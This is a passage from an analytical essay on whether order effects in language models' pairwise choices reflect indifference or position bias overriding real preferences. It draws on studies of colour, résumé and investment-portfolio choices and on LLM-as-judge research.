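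However, the satisficer in their example has a strict ranking, with no ties. Suppose someone will rent any flat that costs less than 1,500 dollars a month and takes the first one on the list, though they would have liked the second much more. The renter's choices never distinguish between the two flats, so the theory treats them as tied, even when the renter values one much more than the other. The renter has ended up with the flat they value less, which is preference distortion in the terms used earlier.

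A researcher can guarantee a tie by making the options identical. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses a study that did this. As *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts, researchers asked passers-by in a mall to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, and nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. So people do break ties by position, apparently without knowing it. But because the stockings were identical, the study can't show whether position would also have outweighed a real difference in quality.

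### Why pooling improves the fit

The improvement in fit from pooling both orders is weaker evidence for indifference than it appears, because the fit would improve whether position bias was breaking ties or overturning preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model has no position term, so it cannot predict any part of an answer that depends on position, and pooling removes that part.

A language model at temperature zero might assign values of 2, 1, 0 and −5 to options a, b, c and d, and add 3 to whichever option comes first. It would pick the first option in any pair among a, b and c, because their values differ by at most 2. It would always reject d, which is at least 5 below the others. After pooling the two orders, a, b and c split 50–50 against each other and all beat d. A utility model that gives a, b and c the same value fits these results perfectly, even though the language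 model assigns them different values. Without pooling, the answers about a, b and c would look like contradictions, and the fit would be worse.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 helps only a little, because ten answers per prompt are often too few to detect the small effect that a real preference has on the pooled percentages. A fairer test would add a position term to the utility model, as Cai and colleagues do, and check for consistent differences in utility between options that had appeared tied.

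Counting every order effect as indifference also gives strange results for weak models. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B, which is also on Mazeika and colleagues' list, always chose the first option, regardless of what the options offered or cost. Their rule would classify it as indifferent between every pair of options in the study, but a simpler explanation is that the options' content had little influence on its answers. GPT-4o showed little or no order bias in the same study, which is at least consistent with it using position only to break ties.

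### A range of amounts, not a single tie

The car example is better evidence, because GPT-4o's choice depends on the order at 3,000 dollars and on the options themselves at 1,000 and 10,000. But if more money is always better, at most one exact amount can be worth the same as the car. If that amount is 3,000 dollars, GPT-4o should take 3,100 dollars over the car in either order. A position bias would instead produce a range of amounts at which the order decides. Mazeika and colleagues report only three amounts, so we know only that any such range includes 3,000 dollars and lies between 1,000 and 10,000.

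The width of the range would give the size of the bias in money. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's value for a quantity of something often rises with the logarithm of the quantity. If that holds here, the gap between m dollars and the car is

g = k ln(m/m₀)

where m₀ is the amount worth exactly as much as the car and k is a constant. With a position bias of β towards the first option, the order decides whenever g is between −β and β, which means that m is between m₀e^(−β/k) and m₀e^(β/k). Being listed first is therefore equivalent to multiplying a sum of money by e^(β/k), which is the square root of the ratio between the two ends of the range.

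If the order decides the choice only for sums between 2,900 and 3,100 dollars, being first is worth about 3% more money, and it is reasonable to call this a tie. If it decides the choice for sums between 1,100 and 9,500 dollars, being first almost triples the value of a sum. GPT-4o would then value the car at about 3,200 dollars but still choose it over 9,000 dollars when the car came first. The published example fits both cases equally well. It does limit the size of the effect, because the range must lie between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, so being first multiplies a sum's value by less than about 3.2. Testing a few more amounts would give a more precise estimate.

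Rubinstein and Salant's theorem would also not apply to GPT-4o if order decided its choices over more than a negligible range of cash amounts. Suppose the model takes whichever comes first when choosing between the car and 2,500 dollars, or between the car and 3,500 dollars, but always takes 3,500 dollars over 2,500. Its choice from a list of 2,500 dollars, the car and 3,500 dollars, in that order, then depends on how it splits the list. If it compares the first two options first, it keeps the 2,500 dollars and then chooses the 3,500 dollars instead. If it compares the last two first, it keeps the car and then chooses the 2,500 dollars, which comes earlier in the list. This violates partition independence.

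Rubinstein and Salant describe another chooser that fits a range better. It holds on to one option while going down the list, gives that option a bonus in every comparison, and switches only when a new option is better by more than the bonus. With two options and a constant bonus, this is the additive model at temperature zero.

### Whether the strategy is learned

Mazeika and colleagues claim that models have learned to use position as a strategy for representing indifference, which is a stronger claim than that position decides close cases. To support it, they would need evidence about training, such as a comparison of the same model at different stages, or evidence that something inside the model detects a tie and triggers the fallback letter. Appendix G has neither. The linear probes read the value of single outcomes, so they don't show how a model handles two outcomes it values equally.

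A simpler explanation is that the model has a prior over option labels, meaning that it favours some letters regardless of the options' content. *Prism-1* (2026) attributes order effects partly to such a prior. If the logit for "A" starts slightly ahead in every prompt, that head start decides the choice when the options are close but not when they are far apart. This would reproduce every row of the car table even if the model did not represent indifference. It would also explain why GPT-4o leans towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", since the two companies trained their models separately and the head start could fall on either letter.

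The two explanations make different predictions about log-odds. If a model uses the letter to choose only when it detects a tie, the letter should have almost no effect when the model strongly prefers one option. If the model has a constant bias toward one letter, swapping the options should shift the log-odds by the same amount however strong the preference is.

Always answering "A" is a poor way to communicate indifference, even if models do mean something by it. Someone who asks GPT-4o once to choose between $3,000 and the car gets the answer "A", which looks like a preference for the money. Forced choices probably do hide a lot of neutrality, since many of the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) often chose "equal" or "depends" when those answers were available.

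### The debate over giving position a price

*Utility Engineering* calculates exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. In an online forum discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun parts of the study suggested also calculating an exchange rate for being in the favoured position, and expected that position to be worth a great deal of money or many lives.

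The paper's first author, Mantas Mazeika, replied by pointing to Appendix G. He compared the models to people who always pick "A" when they are indifferent, and asked how the proposal would work. The critic explained that each outcome would have two versions, one as Option A and one as Option B, each with its own value. But the direction of the bias changed between questions, so a single value for the "A" position might average out to very little. The critic suggested instead assigning a value to whichever position was favoured in each comparison, but then doubted the whole idea and said the argument about neutrality made sense.

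Estimating the value of the favoured position would also have been flawed. If a researcher labels one position as favoured after seeing the answers, the estimated value can never be negative, and random variation alone will make it positive.

A bias that changes direction is hard to reconcile with the claim that each model has one fallback letter, but Rubinstein and Salant's theory allows it, because different rules can apply to different groups of tied options. They also cite experiments in which people tended to choose the second of two options when the options shared drawbacks but had different attractions, and the first when they shared attractions but had different drawbacks.

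The critic had also posted an example that fits the tie-breaking view badly. GPT-4o-mini had to choose between 30 dollars for itself and saving a person from a terminal illness. It took the money 68% of the time when the life was Option A, but chose the life 99.999% of the time when the life was Option B. The log-odds of choosing the life are about −0.75 in the first order and 11.5 in the second. Under the additive model, this implies a value gap of about 5.4 in favour of the life and a bias of about 6.1 towards the second option. Without the bias, GPT-4o-mini would have chosen the life about 99.5% of the time, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives 66%, which looks like a mild preference. On these figures, the model was far from indifferent, and its position bias was large enough to overturn a strong preference.

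The figures are unstable, though. When Mazeika tried the same prompt, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic ran it again with no change to the input, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60% to 40% and sometimes the life by about 90% to 10%. If we use 90% for the first order, the gap rises to about 6.9 and the bias falls to about 4.7, so the model prefers the life in both orders. The additive model implies a large gap either way, but the evidence comes from one prompt and one small model from 2024.

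Another participant defended the paper by arguing that position is just one more source of the random variation that Thurstone's model already allows for. That argument works for pooled data, where each option appears equally often in each position, but it doesn't help predict the answer to a single prompt, where the order is known and the bias pushes in one direction.

The critic's main objection was that the original prompt doesn't say the person will die if the model takes the money, so the model may have been comparing two pieces of good news. When the critic stated the consequences of both options, GPT-4o-mini chose the life over the money more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. With similar rewording, the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o treated as equal to one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so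 the values should be expected to change. He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. If so, whether two options are tied depends on the wording and on how long the model reasons.

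## The case that position overrides real preferences

Mazeika and colleagues count two options as tied when a model picks whichever comes first. Yin and colleagues argue in *Fragile Preferences* that in many of these apparent ties the model does prefer one option, but position overrides that preference. They looked for such preferences by repeating the same questions at a higher temperature.

### Résumés and paint colours

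A June 2025 paper tested three small models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Each model had to pick the stronger of two job candidates, or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. The options came in four tiers of quality, from Best to Weak for résumés and from Ideal to Harsh for colours. Both options in a pair came from the same tier. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal pair was Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and its Harsh pair was Onyx and Obsidian. The models saw every pair in both orders and every set of three in all six orders.

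The models had to answer with the name of the colour or candidate, not a letter. A pull towards "A" therefore can't explain the results for colours, which makes them cleaner evidence about position than most preference studies offer. (The résumé prompts did number the candidates 1 and 2.)

GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, and the team attached invented names, swapping them so that neither résumé benefited from a popular name. The swap mattered because Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though the two names appeared equally often on each résumé.

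### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin and colleagues sort pairs by how often the model picks option a when it sees both orders equally often. At temperature zero, this share should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. A share of 50% means order decided the choice, and the result at temperature 1 matters only in that case.

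| Class | Share for a at temperature 0 | Share for a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | Near 100% or near 0% | Not needed |
| Fragile preference | Near 50% | Significantly above or below 50% |
| Indifference | Near 50% | Not significantly different from 50% |

The example of options worth 5 and 5.1 describes a fragile preference, and the real colour pairs behaved much like it. At temperature 0, all twelve combinations of model and tier picked the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with 600 answers per pair, eight of the twelve showed a significant preference for one colour. In three of them, the split was at least about 60 to 40, which a model with no preference would produce less than one time in a million.

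The results for résumés were weaker, with a significant preference in five of twelve tests. The paper's main text mentions one résumé that a model chose 1.5 times as often as the other, and the most uneven split in the detailed results was 66 to 34.

Chance would explain only one, perhaps two, of the eight significant colour pairs. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, and nobody predicted which colour would be chosen more often, so about one pair in ten would reach significance by chance.

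### Why random answers reveal a direction

Adding randomness can make a preference easier to see. At temperature zero, the model's answer shows only which option is ahead after the position boost. At temperature 1, the answer also depends on the size of the lead, which is larger when the better option has the boost than when the worse one does.

Suppose option a is worth g more than option b, and being listed first adds β to an option's value. Then a leads by β + g when a is listed first, and b leads by β − g when b is. If a bigger lead always means a higher chance of winning, then whenever g is positive, a wins more often when listed first than b does. Since each is listed first equally often, a also wins more often overall. This holds for any shape of noise and any size of bias, provided that the bias is the same for both options and the answers still vary.

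The method can name the wrong option if first place helps one option more than the other. Suppose first place adds 0.5 to an option worth 5 but only 0.2 to an option worth 5.1. Each option leads when it comes first, but the option worth 5 leads by 0.4 and the option worth 5.1 by only 0.3. The lower-valued option therefore wins more often overall, and the method would record a fragile preference for it.

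The bias must also stay the same while the researcher collects the answers, which isn't guaranteed with a model that runs on a company's servers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a study in which models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. In two runs of the same film comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first description 11% of the time and then 49% of the time. If a researcher collected all the answers for one order before such a shift and all those for the other order after it, the change in bias would look like a preference.

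Even when a test correctly identifies which colour a model favours, the preference may have little to do with the colours themselves. Because the model answers with a colour's name, it may favour "Aqua" partly because "Aqua" is a more likely word than "Robin's Egg Blue". Similarly, Claude 3 Haiku reliably favours Christopher Taylor over many comparisons, but this isn't a judgement about who is the better nurse or journalist. A researcher could test whether a model prefers the colour or the word by describing the same colours in other words and seeing whether the model still chooses the same one.

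### What 600 answers can miss

Four colour pairs showed no significant preference, so they count as indifferent. The strength of this evidence for indifference depends on how small a preference the test could have detected.

Yin and colleagues used 100 answers to measure position bias. With that many, a split must be at least 61 to 39 to be significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. They used 600 answers to look for preferences, which lowers the threshold to about 54 to 46. At that sample size, a model whose true split was exactly 54 to 46 would fall short of significance about half the time.

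The true preference can be much stronger than the split, because position bias pulls the averaged share towards 50%. The table shows, under the additive model, how strong a preference could be and still produce a 54 to 46 split. It expresses preference as the share of answers the better option would get without position bias.

| Answers that go to the favoured position | Strongest preference hidden behind a 54–46 split |
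|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 98% | No limit |

The last row has no limit because too few answers go against position. If 98% of answers are for the option listed first, only 2% are for the one listed second. Even if all of that 2% are for the same colour, the overall split is 52 to 48.

GPT-4o-mini chose the first of its two Ideal colours 98% of the time in the first 100 answers at temperature 1. If that rate held, the test could not have found a preference between those colours, however strong it was. In the other eleven pairs, the favoured position got between 60% and 89% of the answers. A non-significant result in these pairs means that, without the bias, the model would choose the better colour at most about 60% of the time. So, if the additive model is roughly right, at least three of the four "indifferent" pairs were close.

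The résumé results are much less informative. In four of the twelve combinations of model and tier, the model chose the same position in all 192 answers at temperature 1. The two résumés therefore necessarily tied, and we can't tell from the answers whether the model was indifferent or had a preference that the position bias overwhelmed. Żatuchin found a less extreme version of the same problem. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%, and excluding those items changed one model's apparent preference by 42 percentage points.

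Raising the temperature further can make the preference easier to detect. With a value gap of 1 and a bias of 4, the better option gets 52.0% of the averaged answers at a temperature of 1, and 600 answers would probably be too few to detect that lead. At a temperature of 3 it gets 55.5%, and 600 answers would probably be enough. A higher temperature also weakens the effect of the preference, but at first it weakens the effect of position more. Some companies don't allow settings that high, and at very high temperatures a model starts to produce answers that aren't on the list.

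### First place for good options, later places for poor ones

In the highest quality tier, every model favoured whichever option came first, and in the lowest, whichever came second. The table gives the percentage of answers that went to the first option at temperature 1.

| Model and task | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
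| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

Yin and colleagues added Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2025, to check that the pattern wasn't limited to small models. Its position bias was about as strong as Claude 3 Haiku's in the second tier and stronger in the other three tiers.

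The satisficer that Rubinstein and Salant describe would also pick the first of two good colours and the second of two bad ones. If satisficing fully explained the model's choices, that would favour the tie-breaking view, because all acceptable options would be interchangeable to the model.

But the preferences at temperature 1 don't fit pure satisficing. To a pure satisficer, any value above the threshold is as good as any other, which Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) call a defining feature of the theory in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*. If the satisficer sometimes starts from the other end of the list, its answers will vary, but it will still choose two acceptable colours equally often across both orders. At temperature zero, the models favoured first place in six of the twelve colour pairs and second place in the other six. At temperature 1, they showed a preference in eight of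 the twelve, so at least two of those preferences must be in pairs where the models favoured first place, and a pure satisficer would have no preference in those pairs.

The other group is no easier to explain. Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer always takes the last of several unacceptable options, so it should also show no preference between two poor colours, yet at least two pairs in this group did show one. In the version that Aguiar and colleagues use, a chooser who finds nothing acceptable goes back and takes the best option. That would explain a preference between poor colours, but it would also mean that order had no effect, and in these pairs order decided almost every answer at temperature zero.

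A looser version of satisficing could still hold. If the threshold varies from one answer to the next, the better of two good colours will pass it more often and be chosen more often overall. Aguiar and colleagues prove that satisficing can fit any set of choice frequencies if the search order can vary freely between sets of options. No choice frequencies could contradict satisficing without limits on search order, so they add restrictions before testing it.

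Choices among three options are harder for satisficing to explain. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three Plain colours, whatever the order. A satisficer takes the middle option only if the first is unacceptable and the middle one is acceptable, so it would take the first if those two were swapped. No fixed threshold can produce "always the middle", and neither can any other rule in Rubinstein and Salant's family, which breaks ties by taking the first or last of the best options. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle one of three Harsh colours 83% of the time.

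Yin and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the pairs. A model may judge each option against a reference point learned in training, and listing an option first may exaggerate its difference from that point, so that good options seem better and bad ones worse. The earlier example of a model that gives extra weight to the first option's value works this way. If a and b are values measured from the reference point and the extra weight is w, the log-odds of choosing a at a temperature of 1 are (1 + w)a − b when a comes first and a − (1 + w)b when it comes second. The position bias is half the difference between these log-odds, w(a + b)/2, so it favours the first option when the pair's average value is above the reference point and the second when it is below. Half their sum is (1 + w/2)(a − b), which always has the same sign as the true gap, a − b, so sampling in both orders at temperature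 1 would still show which option the model values more.

The formula also predicts that the bias grows as the pair moves away from the reference point in either direction. GPT-4o-mini's colours fit this well. Llama 3 8B favoured the first position more in its second tier of colours than in its highest, which doesn't fit. Yin and colleagues admit they don't see how to extend the idea to the preference for the middle of three options.

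Evidence from other tasks suggests that the shift is not universal. Buchanan and Foster mapped the position bias of seven open models over investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. Qwen3-14B favoured the portfolio listed first across the whole range, though less strongly when both were risky. All the models in the study disliked risk, so this weakening is in the direction the reference-point idea predicts, but the bias never reversed to favour the second portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B had a small bias that barely varied across the range.

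Position can matter much less than it did for these colours. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents chose among songs in 48 display positions. When the order was random and the agents chose independently, most models spread their first choices almost evenly over the positions, and more evenly than people did.

The models in *Fragile Preferences* also had to answer without reasoning. Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to exam questions greatly reduced position bias in almost every model they tested. But exam questions have right answers that reasoning can find. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason about portfolios, where the choice depends on taste, the estimated bias grew in all four. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen3-8B's changed from 0.30 towards the first option to 1.14 towards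 the second. Reasoning may help a model answer factual questions without making its preferences less sensitive to order.

### How much value position can cost

Defenders of the tie-breaking view can fairly reply that Yin and colleagues chose the options to be close. They asked each model for colours that it considered comparable, then picked a pair in which neither colour consistently beat the other, so a pair with a robust preference was unlikely to be included. This selection partly explains why order decided all twelve colour pairs at temperature zero, and the result doesn't show how often position decides choices in general. Yin and colleagues accept that even the models' clear preferences were small, so picking the less preferred of two colours such as Onyx and Obsidian matters little.

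Under the additive model, this reply implies a limit on how much value a model can lose to position. At temperature zero, a model picks the lesser option only if the position boost is larger than the value gap. Its loss equals that gap, so it can't exceed the boost. With values of 5 and 5.1 and a boost of 0.2, the model loses 0.1 in one of the two orders, or 0.05 on average if the order is random. On longer lists, the loss can't exceed the difference between the boosts of the most and least favoured positions.

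At higher temperatures the model sometimes picks the lesser option by chance, so the loss from a single choice can exceed the position bias. The average loss that position adds is still modest. With a bias of 3 and a temperature of 1, it is 0.18 when the value gap is 1, about 0.61 when the gap is 3, and 0.13 when the gap is 6. The added loss is largest when the gap is about as large as the bias, because choosing the lesser option loses little value at smaller gaps and the model usually picks the better option at larger ones.

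The position biases in this study were large enough that they could overturn strong preferences. If a model picks the first of two equally good options with probability q, its bias can overturn any preference that it would otherwise follow with a probability below q. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of two Ideal colours 98% of the time, and a bias of that size could overturn a preference of 97 to 3. This would require the bias to stay as strong when the options are further apart, and the study tested small gaps.

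The comparisons between men and women contain a less trivial reversal. GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer women, but among second-tier résumés it also favoured whichever candidate came second, so listing the woman first made the man the more likely choice. At temperature 1, it chose the woman 94% of the time when she came second and 41% of the time when she came first. Under the additive model, it would have chosen her about 76% of the time without the position bias. That three-to-one preference is far from a tie, although the estimate is rough because the figures combine different professions and names.

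An employer may be glad to see position override GPT-4o-mini's preference for women. But position bias still matters when candidates are about equal, just as favouring one gender would be wrong even then. Across all the mixed pairs, the model chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time, a far larger effect than its preference for women.

A candidate who loses a job because of the order in which the options were listed is harmed even if the model rated the person chosen only slightly lower. The small gap also limits the employer's loss only as the model measures it. If the model's scores compress large differences in ability into small gaps, the employer may lose much more than the scores indicate.

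Small losses also add up, especially when the order isn't random. A company that lists applicants alphabetically or by application date puts the same people in the worse position every time. Shuffling the list spreads the disadvantage more fairly, but as Yin and colleagues point out, it only randomises who benefits, and the model still picks the lesser option just as often.

### What turns on the word "indifferent"

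Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on every number. The options worth 5 and 5.1 are tied under Rubinstein and Salant's definition, because the chooser takes whichever comes first. The option worth 5.1 is preferred under Yin and colleagues' definition, because it wins more often at temperature 1. Both definitions predict the same answers at every temperature, so neither can be wrong about the model. A researcher who wants to know what a model will do at temperature zero can use Rubinstein and Salant's definition, and Yin and colleagues' is better suited to finding out what it would do without the bias.

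Experiments can measure the size of the position bias and whether it shrinks as the gap between the options grows. If it shrinks, the fragile preferences in the study are close to the worst distortion that position can cause, and calling them ties is only slightly inaccurate. If it stays constant, they are mild cases of that distortion. Experiments can also test whether a preference found at temperature 1 survives a change of wording. If it doesn't, the model never had much of a preference for position to distort.

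*Fragile Preferences* reports a result that can't be explained as breaking a tie. GPT-4o-mini chose Pale Coral over Emerald Green in both orders, which is a real preference under either definition. But when Yin and colleagues offered it Emerald Green, Pale Coral and Beige, in that order, it consistently chose Emerald Green. Order may not be the only cause, because adding Beige also changed the set of options.

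## Do order effects fade as the gap in value grows?

The colour and résumé results come from options that were close in value, so they can't show what position does when one option is much better. A direct test uses pairs with a range of value gaps and records how often swapping the order of the options changes the answer. If position only breaks ties, order should decide most choices between equal options and almost none once the gap is more than trivial. If position overrides real preferences, order should still change answers at gaps large enough to matter. If the model has no stable preferences, order effects should have little relation to the size of the gap.

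The first two predictions both imply that order effects fade as the value gap grows. Even under the additive model, a position bias of any size stops changing answers at temperature zero once the gap exceeds it. The useful questions are how large the gap can be before order effects disappear, and whether the position bias, measured in log-odds, shrinks as the gap grows.

The value gap also has to be measured separately from the order test. If pairs count as close because the model's choice changes with order, the argument is circular, as it is with Mazeika and colleagues' low-confidence pairs. Even a model that always picks the first option would then appear to show order effects only between close options, because all its pairs would count as close. Researchers can avoid this by building pairs in which one option is better in every respect, scoring each option on its own, or using log-odds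 to estimate the gap and the order bias separately.

### Identical portfolios and clearly better ones

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on pairs of investment portfolios. They could read the logits directly for seven of these, which were open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of Option A and Option B, and ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the answer. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, giving 170 possible portfolios.

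In one set of prompts, both options were the same portfolio, so the value gap was zero. In another, one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk than the other. In other pairs, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, so the choice depended on the model's attitude to risk. The models saw each pair of different portfolios in both orders, and each portfolio's label changed with its position.

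For identical portfolios, Buchanan and Foster calculated a reflexivity index:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index R is 1 if the model splits its answers evenly between the two labels and 0 if it always gives the same one. When "A" and "B" are the only possible answers, R is twice the probability of the less likely label. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.088, so the less likely label had an average probability of about 4%.

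Seven of the twelve models, including GPT-4o (0.009) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.000), scored below 0.02, which means they gave one label more than 99% of the time. Only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B came near an even split, at about 60–40 and 58–42.

Small changes to the prompt changed some of these scores a lot. Ministral's rose from 0.088 to 0.725 when the prompt gave the same figures in a compact layout, and Gemma 2's fell from 0.797 to 0.173 when the instructions used different words for "options" and "choose". Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 31B stayed near zero throughout.

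All twelve models had a perfect score for monotonicity, which requires a model to favour the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. But Buchanan and Foster averaged the log-odds over the two orders before scoring, which removed the position bias. A model whose position bias outweighed its preference for the better portfolio would still get a perfect score, even though its answer changed with the order. The monotonicity scores, even together with the low reflexivity scores, therefore don't establish that position affects only choices between equal portfolios.

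### What happened to the raw choices

An appendix to the paper reports the uncorrected choices of the seven open models. It gives the share of pairs in which position decided the choice, meaning that the model's more likely label stayed the same after the portfolios swapped places. Each model was tested on 180 pairs of each kind.

| Pair of portfolios | Average value gap, in log-odds | Pairs decided by position |
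|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return but higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal in value according to the fitted utility | 1.8 | 42% |

Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in the first row, which puts the true rate below about 0.3%. This is good evidence that order effects fade. The portfolios' own figures determine which one is better, so the evidence isn't circular. The averages in the middle column are useful only for ranking the three groups, because they pool models whose logits respond to value with very different strength. Gemma 4's logits are roughly 40 times as responsive as Llama 3.1 8B's.

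In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, reversing the order of the options would have changed the investor's portfolio in 14% of the pairs that traded return against risk. This contradicts their results section, where they write that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and conclude that the bias has no economic consequence because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. The data fit better with the weaker claim in their introduction, that the instability becomes observable only near indifference.

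The fitted utility is expected return minus a penalty for risk. Dividing a model's average position bias by the effect of one unit of utility on its log-odds therefore converts the bias into percentage points of risk-adjusted return. On randomly chosen pairs, the bias is equivalent to about 0.4 points for Gemma 4 and between 2 and 3 points for each of the other six models. On the pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for their main estimates, it reaches 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. An investor would hardly consider two portfolios tied if one were worth 2 points a year more than the other.

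The raw choices cover only the open models. For the five closed models, the paper reports only monotonicity scores after the correction, so we don't know whether order ever led them to choose a clearly worse portfolio.

### Whether the bias itself shrinks

If the bias were constant, it would be as strong between different portfolios as between identical ones. The reflexivity scores allow a rough check, because a score of R corresponds to a bias of ln(2/R − 1) in log-odds. The scores are averages over many portfolios, so the formula gives a lower limit for the average size of the bias.

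| Model | Bias on identical portfolios (at least) | Average bias on different portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 0.7, towards the second |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9 | 1.0, towards the second |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In six of the seven models, the bias was larger when the portfolios were identical. Some of the averages in the last column are small partly because the bias changes direction from pair to pair, but this can't explain the drop from 7.7 to 1.6 in Qwen3-14B, which favoured the first portfolio across the whole range of returns and risks. A fixed preference for one label would not shrink like this. Mazeika and colleagues' account, in which the model falls back on a letter when it has no other basis for choosing, predicts a drop of this kind.

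However, the drop may have more to do with identical wording than with equal value. Llama 3.1 70B's bias was about three times as large on identical portfolios as on different ones. But when Buchanan and Foster sorted the pairs of different portfolios into three groups by how difficult the choice should be, the model's average bias varied by less than 0.1 between groups. It should have varied more if the bias shrank steadily as the gap in value grew. A model can detect that two descriptions match word for word without valuing either, and few real choices are between identically worded options. I therefore expect identical pairs to exaggerate the effect of position on options that are merely close in value.

 

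Training can reduce a model's tendency to answer ties with a fixed letter. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk, and penalised it for favouring either label when two portfolios were identical. Its reflexivity score rose from 0.84 to about 0.99, close to an even split, and it still favoured the better portfolio in every clear pair.

### Adding a third, worse portfolio

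Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. Under the logit model, this should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. They measure this with the index 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two.

Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 means the log-odds changed by about 2.7, which would turn a 50–50 split into 94–6. A score of 0.920 means they changed by about 0.16, which would turn 50–50 into 54–46. The odds for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from 50 answers per prompt, so some of the apparent change is sampling noise.

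The index penalizes models that respond strongly to value. Gemma 4's change is equivalent to less than 2 percentage points of risk-adjusted return and Llama 3.1 8B's to about 4, which reverses their ranking on the index.

Buchanan and Foster argue that the same sensitivity to position causes the failures of both reflexivity and independence, because the two scores vary together. But the correlation across the twelve models is weak, at about 0.24. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 for reflexivity and 0.802 for independence, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. They also corrected the independence scores for position, so a simple preference for one position can't explain the failures of independence.

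The failures complicate the idea of a value gap. If an irrelevant third portfolio can change the gap between two others, the gap depends partly on the rest of the list. Two portfolios might be nearly tied on one list and clearly separated on another. In that case, a graph of order effects against the gap would hold only for the kind of list the researcher used.

### Models as judges

Researchers noticed earlier that closeness matters when models judge other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, usually towards the first answer. In 2024, Lin Shi and others measured how often judges kept their choice when the answers were swapped, and found that position mattered most when the two answers were close in quality. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that the favoured position differed between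 models.

This supports the tie-breaking view, but a gap in quality measured from outside is not the same as the gap in value the judge sees. A judge may see no difference between two answers that people consider far apart. Its order effect would then occur at a large gap in quality but a small gap in value. The distinction matters less to users of the verdicts, such as those training another model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the drawbacks of training on AI feedback.

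Those judges are now old models. In October 2026, Li and colleagues found much smaller effects in recent large models, though they tested exam questions rather than judging. Moving the correct answer changed accuracy by 20.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 4 to 8 points for the seven larger models, averaged over four prompt formats in English. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when extended reasoning was on.

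If a model can reliably answer an exam question, the gap in value between the right option and the wrong ones should be large, so both views predict small order effects. The results on translated questions are more informative. Moving the correct answer changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, even when the model was prompted to think step by step. This fits the idea that position matters more when a model is less certain of the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed by 3.6 points in English, 6.0 in Arabic and 20.8 in Chinese, which fits less well unless the model is much less certain in Chinese than in Arabic.

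Li and colleagues didn't measure how certain each model was of each question, so their results can't settle the point. They also measured changes in total accuracy, which can hide order effects. If moving the correct answer fixes as many mistakes as it causes, accuracy stays the same.

### Strong order effects between plainly different options

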